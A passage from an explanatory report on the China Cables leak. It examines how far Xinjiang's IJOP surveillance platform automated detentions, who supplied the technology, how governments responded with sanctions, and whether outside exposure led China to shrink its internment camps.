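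Most of these triggers are simple rules, though a test for "normal" electricity use needs a baseline. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the IJOP's servers, so they could see what the app required officials to do but not how the central system made its lists. Machine learning may have played a part in making them, and an app and four short bulletins are too little evidence to rule it out.

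Mulvenon also called the platform a "command and control" system, and the app supports that description. Human Rights Watch found that supervisors used it to assign tasks to junior officials, and that it scored those officials on their performance. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), an account of a leaked police database, opens with an order that police in Ürümqi received through an automated system. People still made the decision, but they worked to a deadline, were scored, and followed a rule that favoured internment.

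Human Rights Watch (2020) found the same division of labour in the Aksu List, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from part of Aksu prefecture. Radio Free Asia received it from an anonymous source in late 2018. The columns record when officials detained each person, why, and in which batch the IJOP had flagged them. The system flagged most of them for their relationships, for their communications, or for travelling or staying with someone the authorities distrusted. According to the group, officials then weighed the person's "general performance" and other information, and administrative officials, including police, made the decision without prosecutors or courts.

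One entry concerns a woman the researchers call Ms. T. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. When the researchers rang the number, her sister answered. She said police had asked Ms. T about her specifically, and that she had since heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

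The evidence that the list is genuine is reasonably good. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search for court verdicts on 20 people with listed crimes found nothing, but the public database has many gaps. The greater limitation for the dispute over automation is that the list includes only detainees, so it cannot show how often officials looked at a name from the IJOP and let the person go. The only figures on this in the leak are in Bulletin 14.

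Those figures hint at local discretion. Hotan sent 75 per cent of its names to camps, while Kezhou sent only 28 per cent. Hotan also made 542 of the 706 criminal detentions, while Kashgar, with five times as many names as Hotan, listed none. This is far from conclusive, because the prefectures may have received different mixtures of tags, but the pattern would be odd if a machine was deciding the outcomes.

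Kang (2025), a reporter for the Associated Press, describes a cruder method of grading in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*. Administrators in Xinjiang rated people as high, medium or low risk, often from a score out of 100. They took points off for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. This method is an algorithm only in the sense that any points table is one. "Arrest by algorithm" fairly describes the way many people came to the attention of the police, but it attributes too much of what happened next to the software rather than to the officials who set and applied the rules.

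### Who supplied the technology

The IJOP's direct suppliers were Chinese. Procurement notices that Human Rights Watch examined name a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. Another CETC company developed the app. In March 2016 CETC announced a government contract for a program that would collate data on everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

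The Associated Press investigation traces Xinjiang's police surveillance to older American technology. Three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government told Kang that after the 2009 riots, officials decided the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the authorities regarded as separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. Xinjiang's police and data systems already ran on American technology, but their databases were not connected. The government set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies, and wanted complete information on people it considered suspicious and their relatives going back three generations. IBM cited the riots in a sales pamphlet in August 2009. After buying the police analysis software i2 in 2011, IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell the software to Chinese police.

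Landasoft later copied i2, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, and used it as the basis for a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM replied that it had ended relations with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. Both accounts can be true, since Landasoft could have copied i2 without IBM selling it to the bureau. How Landasoft's platform related to the IJOP is less clear, because the procurement notices point to CETC.

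More recent research has examined where the data is stored. In *Hardwired Repression*, written for the American non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved and picked out those that mentioned data centres. Documents from 2024 and 2025 still referred to American and Taiwanese technology. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that governs cities and runs farms and companies.

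The corps also runs a vocational school in Yanqi county, which in October 2024 ordered a "smart campus" system for about $113,000. The specification includes 15 facial recognition devices from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision, at the cafeteria and building entrances, and computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards. The system sends staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. Kondi warns against generalising from the case, and the specification does not prove that the equipment was installed. The order is good evidence that institutions in Xinjiang were still buying automated monitoring seven years after the bulletins, but it covers meals and dormitories at one school and does not show how the IJOP selected names in 2017.

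## What governments did after the leak

Some governments were acting on Xinjiang before the China Cables came out, so the order of events matters in judging what the leak changed. These were the main steps outside China:

| Date | Step | Connection with the China Cables |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2019 | US Senate passes a Uyghur bill | Before publication |
| 9 October 2019 | US adds Xinjiang police and eight companies to the Entity List | Before publication |
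| 26 November 2019 | Mike Pompeo calls for detainees' release | Responds directly to the leak |
| 3 December 2019 | US House passes its own version of the bill | None in the text, but members cite leaked papers in debate |
| 19 December 2019 | European Parliament resolution | Names the leak in its title |
| 17 June 2020 | Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act becomes law | No mention |
| 9 July 2020 | US Treasury sanctions the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and Zhu Hailun | No mention, but wording that matches the telegram |
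| March 2021 | EU, British and Canadian sanctions | Later in time |

### Before publication

The US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese bodies on its Entity List more than six weeks before ICIJ published the leak. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 local police bureaus under it, the Xinjiang Police College and eight companies. The companies include the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Exporters need a licence to send items covered by US export rules to any of the 28. The department refuses these licences by default, except for a few categories such as items that protect against chemical and biological agents.

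The department said it acted because these bodies had taken part in, or enabled, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities. Publication of the leak cannot have caused this decision. The list includes the police of all four prefectures in Bulletin No. 14, but it omits some bodies that a reader of the leaked papers might expect to find. Neither the Political and Legal Affairs Commission nor the front-line command, which gave the police their instructions, is on it. The eight companies listed do not include CETC, the state-owned group behind the IJOP.

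Congress had also begun work on a bill before the leak. It was introduced in January 2019 and passed the Senate on 11 September, according to ProPublica's tracking page, *UIGHUR Act of 2019*. In October the State Department announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang, and on the 29th Britain criticised China at the United Nations on behalf of 23 states.

### The first month

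Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, gave the most direct response. At a news conference on 26 November, he said the documents showed that the abuses were "intentional" and "ongoing", and he hoped they would encourage other countries to speak up. Lee (2019) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. criticizes China for abuses revealed by leaked cables*, that Pompeo gave no warning of sanctions. The United States was trying to negotiate an end to its trade war with China at the time.

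Other governments were more guarded in the reactions collected in ICIJ's *End Detention ‘Immediately,’ US Says as World Reacts to China Cables*. Britain asked China to give UN observers unrestricted access. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said the world could not look away "if actually hundreds of thousands of Uighurs are held in camps", without endorsing the documents. Ireland, Japan and the European Commission expressed concern about Xinjiang in statements that did not mention the leak.

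A week later the House of Representatives passed its version of the Uyghur bill with one vote against, according to Pelosi's *Floor Speech in Support of Uighur Intervention and Global Humanitarian Unified Response* (2019). The text, U.S. Congress' *Uighur Intervention and Global Humanitarian Unified Response Act of 2019* (2019), has a print date of 31 October, so its drafters had finished it before the leak was published.

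Members brought up the leak in the debate, according to the Congressional Record's *Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2019* (2019). Albio Sires, a New Jersey Democrat, said leaked documents had just confirmed how severe the abuses were. Chris Smith, a Republican from the same state, credited both The New York Times and ICIJ. But the phrases Smith and his colleague Brad Sherman quoted, such as "absolutely no mercy" and "organs of dictatorship", were Xi Jinping's and came from the Xinjiang Papers. Smith also said the leaked papers contained plans to intern between one and three million people, a figure that does not appear in the China Cables. Since the Senate had already passed a bill and 128 members had co-sponsored Smith's, the leaks probably affected the tone of the debate more than its result.

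The European Parliament tied its response much more closely to the China Cables. The leak appears in the title of its record of the 19 December vote, *Situation of the Uyghur in China (China-cables)* (European Parliament, 2019), and in the title of the joint motion that five political groups had put forward two days earlier. In that motion, the European Parliament (2019) described the documents as authenticated by leading experts and as confirming earlier research. It asked EU governments to look for ways to stop exports of technology that China was using for surveillance, and to freeze the assets of the officials responsible if that seemed likely to work.

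The motion also has some mistakes. It cites the China Cables as evidence that leaders "at the highest political level" had been preparing the repression since April 2014, but the oldest dated paper in the leak is from June 2017, and the evidence about 2014 is in the Xinjiang Papers. It says the documents show that Chinese embassies were instrumental in tracking down Uyghurs abroad, although Bulletin No. 2 shows only that the IJOP had consular records. It also welcomes the US Congress's adoption of a Uyghur act, but only the House had passed that version, and a different bill became law six months later.

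The European Parliament could not impose sanctions itself. EU foreign ministers had already agreed on 9 December to begin work on a general sanctions regime for human rights abuses.

### Laws and sanctions in 2020 and 2021

The U.S. Congress passed the *Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020* in May 2020, and President Donald Trump signed it on 17 June. The act requires the president to report every year on who is responsible for torture, prolonged detention without trial and similar abuses in Xinjiang. The president must freeze their American assets and bar them from the United States, unless he certifies that a waiver is in the national interest.

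Congress dropped the House bill's export controls, the part most relevant to the bulletins, from the final act. Under the House bill, the president would have had to identify technology critical for surveillance, facial recognition or detention, and require licences for exporting it to anywhere in China.

Neither the House bill nor the act mentions the leak. The House bill named only Chen Quanguo among the Xinjiang officials responsible, while the act also names Zhu Hailun, as the man "who crafted many of the policies implemented in the region". Congress may have added Zhu because of the China Cables, where his name is on the telegram and his notes are on the bulletins. But Congress gave no source, and his position as security chief was public anyway.

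The link to the leak is stronger in *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* (2020), which the U.S. Department of the Treasury published on 9 July 2020. The department imposed sanctions on Chen, Zhu, the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, the bureau's leader at the time, Wang Mingshan, and its former leader, Huo Liujun. It froze any property they had in the United States and generally prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The department wrote that Zhu's policies for the camps included not allowing "escapes" and "abnormal deaths". Both phrases are in the telegram, and the quotation marks suggest that someone at the Treasury was working from it or from press reports about it. This is the best evidence that the leak contributed to a sanctions decision, although it does not show that the Treasury would have spared Zhu without the leak.

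The Treasury's description of the police data system has less support in the leaked papers. It said the bureau had deployed the IJOP, which it called an AI system, and it repeated press reports that the technology "looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance". The bulletins never mention appearance. Journalists may have confused the IJOP with facial recognition cameras. The Treasury sanctioned the former head of the Political and Legal Affairs Commission but did not list the commission itself.

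In March 2021, sixteen months after the leak, the EU, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. By then governments had also seen the Karakax List and the American sanctions, so the timing is weak evidence that the China Cables influenced the decision.

The more far-reaching economic measures concerned forced labour. Later in 2021 the United States passed a law that presumes goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars their import. The EU has since banned products of forced labour from anywhere. The telegram's rules on finding work for former detainees are relevant to forced labour, but they contain nothing about particular factories or exports.

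### Burned papers and a "graduation"

Chinese officials responded publicly with a propaganda campaign. The foreign ministry accused Pompeo of double standards on terrorism and of interfering in China's affairs (Global Times, *Pompeo’s remarks on Xinjiang are ‘clichés full of political bias and lies’*, 2019). State media attacked the foreign coverage and published a letter in which a former camp "student" told Americans to "shut up". Global Times insisted in an editorial that the West "cannot have any influence on Xinjiang" (quoted in Turkistan Times, *International Pressure Forced China to Shift on Uyghur Camps*).

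Less publicly, officials tried to stop further leaks. *China Tightens Up on Info After Xinjiang Leaks*, an Associated Press report carried by Voice of America, drew on interviews with four people in contact with government employees in Xinjiang. They said senior officials began meeting at the regional Party headquarters days after The New York Times published the Xinjiang Papers, and kept meeting after the China Cables appeared. University teachers and district officials in Ürümqi had to delete work groups on social media and any sensitive data on their computers, phones and cloud storage. The authorities also arrested some government workers while looking for the source. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist in exile, said they had detained his wife's parents, siblings and in-laws, who as far as he knew had no part in the leaks.

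One former detainee living abroad told the agency that eight officers had searched his ex-wife's home for his release papers and threatened her with life in prison if she could not produce them. These accounts are second-hand and mostly anonymous, and the Xinjiang government did not answer the agency's questions.

The burning of documents, the best-known detail, began before the news coverage. Three of the agency's sources said that in October 2019 officials ordered community offices to burn paper forms with residents' personal details, including whether they were in detention. That month, a local official told an acquaintance abroad that his office's shelves were "totally empty". The burning could still have been a reaction to the leak itself, because Asiye Abdulaheb had posted a page from her file on Twitter in June.

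The burning may not have destroyed much information, either. According to Lee's report, staff entered the contents of these forms into a database. Other orders in October moved all information about the camps to offline databases in rooms with restricted access. Officials seem to have wanted to keep the records but make them harder to steal.

In December 2019 Shohrat Zakir, the chairman of the regional government, announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. The European Parliament objected that he had offered no proof. Even if every detainee did leave the camps, they may not have been free, because the telegram provided for further compulsory training and then monitoring.

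Tursunay Ziyawudun, whom the magazine Domino Theory interviewed, had a similar experience. The police released her on 25 December 2018, after 327 days in detention over two periods, and then put her under a kind of house arrest. They gave her an apartment with a Han couple, who at one point tried to make her drink alcohol.

### Did exposure shrink the camps?

Jan Švec, a political scientist in Prague, argues in the journal *Modern China* that foreign pressure pushed China to wind down the camps earlier than it had planned. His employer, the Institute of International Relations, describes his method as process tracing in its summary, *New research argues that international pressure pushed China to change course*. Process tracing means reconstructing a sequence of decisions and looking for evidence of what led from one to the next. Švec divides the years from 2014 to 2022 into phases of open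 experimentation, concealment, partial acknowledgement, and then downsizing.

Švec considers a planned closure in 2019 unlikely because Chinese officials had wanted the camps to last. In May 2017 Chen Quanguo warned colleagues that some detainees might not be transformed "in three years, nor in five years". The telegram calls the camps a "strategic, critical and long-term measure". In June 2018 Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, said at an internal meeting that re-education "must be adhered to for a long time", and Chen said that people with sentences of up to ten years would go to the camps. As late as spring 2019, officials were still giving people re-education terms of several years.

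In a 2024 paper, *Innovating Repression*, Adrian Zenz argues that Xinjiang officials tested methods of "de-extremification" on a small scale and that Chen then applied them to the whole region. Zhao later described a five-year plan to stabilise Xinjiang in 2017, consolidate in 2018, normalise in 2019 and reach "comprehensive stability" by 2021. Zenz takes Chen's departure from his post in December 2021 as a sign that the plan had succeeded. Švec replies that the Party retired Chen the following year, two years before the usual age, which would be unusual treatment for an official who had succeeded.

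In March 2019, eight months before the leak and seven before the Entity List decision, China told the UN Human Rights Council that the programme was a special measure for a special time and would be "gradually downsized, leading to its completion". This weakens any account in which the China Cables closed the camps. The statement fits Švec's broader argument, since China made it while answering UN criticism from 2018. Zenz could equally read it as announcing a plan that had reached its third year. It may also have been meant to placate critics, since officials in Xinjiang were still handing out long sentences that spring.

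People were also leaving the camps well before the leak. Švec cites releases in the spring of 2019 as a sign of hasty downsizing, but at least some of those people may simply have completed the term set out in the telegram. On its timetable, someone interned in the summer of 2017 could have finished between late 2018 and early 2019. The rules can explain why many people left at that time, but not why officials stopped refilling the camps.

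Zenz's explanation has a gap here too. The yearly goals that Zhao listed concern stability, and none is to close the camps. The government could have normalised its control of Xinjiang in 2019 and kept the camps open, especially if it considered them a long-term measure. But "long-term" is vague, and might have meant five years.

Björn Alpermann, a specialist on contemporary China at the University of Würzburg, told Domino Theory that it is always difficult to show that outside pressure caused a particular decision by the Chinese government. This case is difficult because the known internal speeches show what officials wanted in 2017 and 2018, but the decision to close the camps came later. A record of leaders discussing the closure and their reasons for it would settle much of the dispute, but neither side has produced one.

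There is better evidence that exposure affected how the camps looked, though changing their appearance was much easier than releasing the people inside. Shawn Zhang, a student in Canada, published a database of satellite images of the camps in 2018. Laura Murphy, a human rights professor at Sheffield Hallam University, recalls that the watchtowers came down soon afterwards "because we could see them from space".

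The ICIJ article on Švec's research credits the leak with more influence than his evidence supports. Its headline says that ICIJ's investigation "spurred" Beijing's retreat, and the article cites his finding that Google searches for "Xinjiang" rose by 236 per cent between September and December 2019. Search traffic measures public interest abroad, not decisions in Beijing. ICIJ also reports his argument that exposure probably mattered more than sanctions because the changes began before the major sanctions. But the changes also began before the China Cables were published, so by the same reasoning the leak cannot have started them.

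Švec accepts that the threat of sanctions, present since at least 2018, may have influenced Chinese leaders. He thinks the most likely cause of the downsizing was a combination of foreign pressure and a belief that the security threat had receded, which seems the most reasonable view on the available evidence. The downsizing was already under way when the China Cables were published, but the leak may have hastened the "graduation" announcement, which came only weeks later.

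### The position in 2026

Some of the camps appear to have closed, but Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were still in prison. Gene Bunin, who runs the Xinjiang Victims Database, told Domino Theory that most of the 500,000 to 1,000,000 people sent to the camps between 2017 and 2019 are no longer in detention, although officials have put some of them into forced labour. He estimates that courts sentenced another half a million people to prison and that about half of them are still there. The road worker in the leaked court document received ten years in 2018, so he would still be in prison unless the authorities have released him early.

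Grose, in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, uses government reports and officials' diaries to argue that long prison terms have replaced short-term internment. He finds that labour programmes continue to relocate hundreds of thousands of people and that boarding schools increasingly separate Uyghur children from their families. Human Rights Watch describes continuing mass surveillance and tight limits on travel, and says that Uyghurs who visit from abroad are pressured to inform on activists.

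The legal basis for the American sanctions is still in place. The Entity List rule has no expiry date, and the committee of government departments that manages the list must vote unanimously to remove a name. The Treasury sanctioned Zhu and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau under a 2017 executive order, so those sanctions do not depend on the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act. The act's sanctions powers were due to end in June 2025, but Congress has extended them to June 2030.

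Even if the law is extended, the president can lift sanctions on individuals. Human Rights Watch mentions no such removals in its review of ten years of government responses, and it counts the European, British and Canadian sanctions of 2021 among the important steps. It complains that the "earlier strong response has fizzled", and it wants governments to sanction more officials and to pass and enforce more bans on goods made with forced labour.
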